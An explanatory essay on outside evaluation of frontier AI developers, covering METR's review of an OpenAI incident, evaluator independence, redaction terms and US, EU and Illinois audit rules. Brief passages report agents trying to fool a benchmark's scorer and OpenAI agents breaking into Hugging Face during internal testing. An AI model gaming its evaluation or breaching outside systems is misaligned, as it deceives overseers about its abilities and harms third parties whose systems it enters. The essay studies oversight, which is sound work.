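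The investigators had planned to stay for two days. In their first report, they questioned how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and in their second, they noted that the data were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back twice. The extra time helped them learn, on the third visit, that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was an agent's name and not a phase of a project, as they had thought.

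The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 in API credits. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

OpenAI had described agents searching for the benchmark's answers, but METR concluded that their main aim was to understand how the scoring worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

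Reviews like these have found gaps in developers' monitoring, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours.

Neither assessment was designed to check a risk rating. To check one, an evaluator at the hospital developer would need to rerun the tests with a better scaffold, read the records behind the decision and attend the meeting where staff discussed it. Charnock and colleagues list meetings and decision records among the things embedded evaluators could see, so such access could reveal the three choices that lowered the figure from 70% to 51%.

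Findings from a short visit also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their agents' tools and monitoring. If a fault appears at a random time and any review under way finds it at once, one three-week review a year leaves it undetected for about 23 weeks on average. A three-week review every quarter cuts this to about four weeks but takes evaluators four times as much work.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That seems right for the largest developers, given how fast the systems change. The obstacle is a shortage of staff. Few organisations are qualified to do the work, and evaluators who move into one company's offices have less time to test other companies' models.

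### Keeping evaluators independent

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, although it accepted API credits. But it depends on companies continuing to give it access. METR admits it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would not face this problem, because the company could not refuse future visits.

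OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report included more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR states at the front of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust METR on this, which is better than having to trust OpenAI.

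Charnock and colleagues want stricter terms, under which the developer could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would distort the public record. If 30 of 100 reviews found a serious problem and developers blocked half of those reports, the public would see 85 reports, of which 18% rather than 30% would describe a serious problem. Under their version of the clause, the public would still learn that each review had taken place, and so could treat the 15 missing reports as a warning.

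The prospect of a future job can compromise evaluators as well. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they take paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would make recruitment harder in a field where people often move between research and industry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on California's AI law, notes that one of its co-authors has since joined Anthropic and that a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Banning everyone with such ties would leave few experts, so evaluators should at least have to disclose those ties.

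### Duties and promises

Several laws and agreements now call for outside checks, but they cover different things and few are binding.

| Measure | What outsiders check | Force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The model's dangerous capabilities and conduct | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | In use; fines under the Act possible since August |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance with the law | Binding | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
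| White House accord | "Model safety" | Voluntary | Companies have until 31 December to hire auditors |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The model, before release | Voluntary | Framework finalised; threshold classified |
| Chief executives' promises | Internal systems and practices | Voluntary | Anthropic has promised ongoing access; OpenAI has promised employee-like access |

The EU's Code comes closest to checking the rating itself, because it calls for qualified, independent evaluators to test the model. But the developer judges whether its model qualifies for the Code's "similarly safe or safer" exemption, so it has some control over whether outsiders test it.

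Illinois adopted its law in July 2026. It goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift away from relying only on what developers report about themselves.

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, not whether its model is safe. An auditor could confirm that the hospital developer had published a framework and followed it without asking whether six networks out of ten was a sensible warning score. The duty to hire an auditor applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and the penalties are small for companies of that size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026).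 In an earlier example, a month's delay cost $10 million, so a developer that cared only about money might prefer the fine.

The White House accord covers the whole country but is much weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed it in September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", and the government announced no way to enforce it. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December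 deadline by signing a contract.

The June order invites developers to give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, Goryachev (2026) reports that the White House reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the EU's Code suggests for most risks. If a company hands over its model only a week before release, the government has time only for quick tests.

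The chief executives' promises would give outside evaluators the deepest access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has committed the company to giving an outside team desks, company laptops and the same permissions as Anthropic's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. But either company could go back on its promise, and would be most tempted to if the evaluators found something serious.

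### Should governments require testing?

Some critics of the current arrangements want binding rules. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Mandatory government testing before release would apply to careless companies as well as careful ones. It would also let officials compare models on the same tests, and no company would fall behind a competitor by agreeing to a delay.

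Governments may not be ready to check developers' ratings well. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework and argued that governing AI requires seeing how the most advanced capabilities are developing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal reads like a list of duties but omits the steps that its main requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on. A compulsory test with a pass mark would be especially hard to design. GPT-6 Astra's conduct varied so much between hacking tests that the choice of test could decide whether it passed.

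This objection is stronger against a pass mark than against compulsory testing. A government could require access to every leading model and use the test results to set the level of oversight, without yet deciding which score should block a release. Testing should start before release, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

Others prefer voluntary testing and public disclosure, mainly because they fear regulation will slow American companies down. CGTN (2026) quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, as calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". Ziosi and her co-authors defend a middle position, "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. This gives lawmakers evidence before they commit to detailed rules that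 might soon be obsolete.

Under a purely voluntary system, the company with the most to hide can stay out. Taking part also carries legal risks. Charnock and colleagues give the example of the bank Capital One, which a US court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators in may likewise create evidence that someone could use against it, a risk that a competitor avoids by refusing. Publishing results helps the public judge only the companies that volunteer.

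A third group worries that voluntary testing will turn into licensing without clear rules. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that in early November the administration was still refusing to release details of the testing.

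Under such a system, the hospital developer would not know which result might stop its release, how long a decision would take or how to challenge it. Officials could also favour one company over another, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

Defenders of official discretion can reply that no rulebook will cover every danger. If a test reveals an unexpected ability to attack power stations, the government needs to act that week, even if the ability isn't on any published list. Some secrecy is also necessary, because a developer that knew the test tasks could train its model on them, and publishing a detailed threshold might give attackers useful ideas.

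That justifies emergency powers and private test questions, but not secret procedures. The government could publish who makes the decision, what kinds of evidence count, how many days officials have to decide, and where a company can appeal, without revealing any test tasks. It could also make each emergency restriction expire after a few weeks unless officials give written reasons for renewing it.
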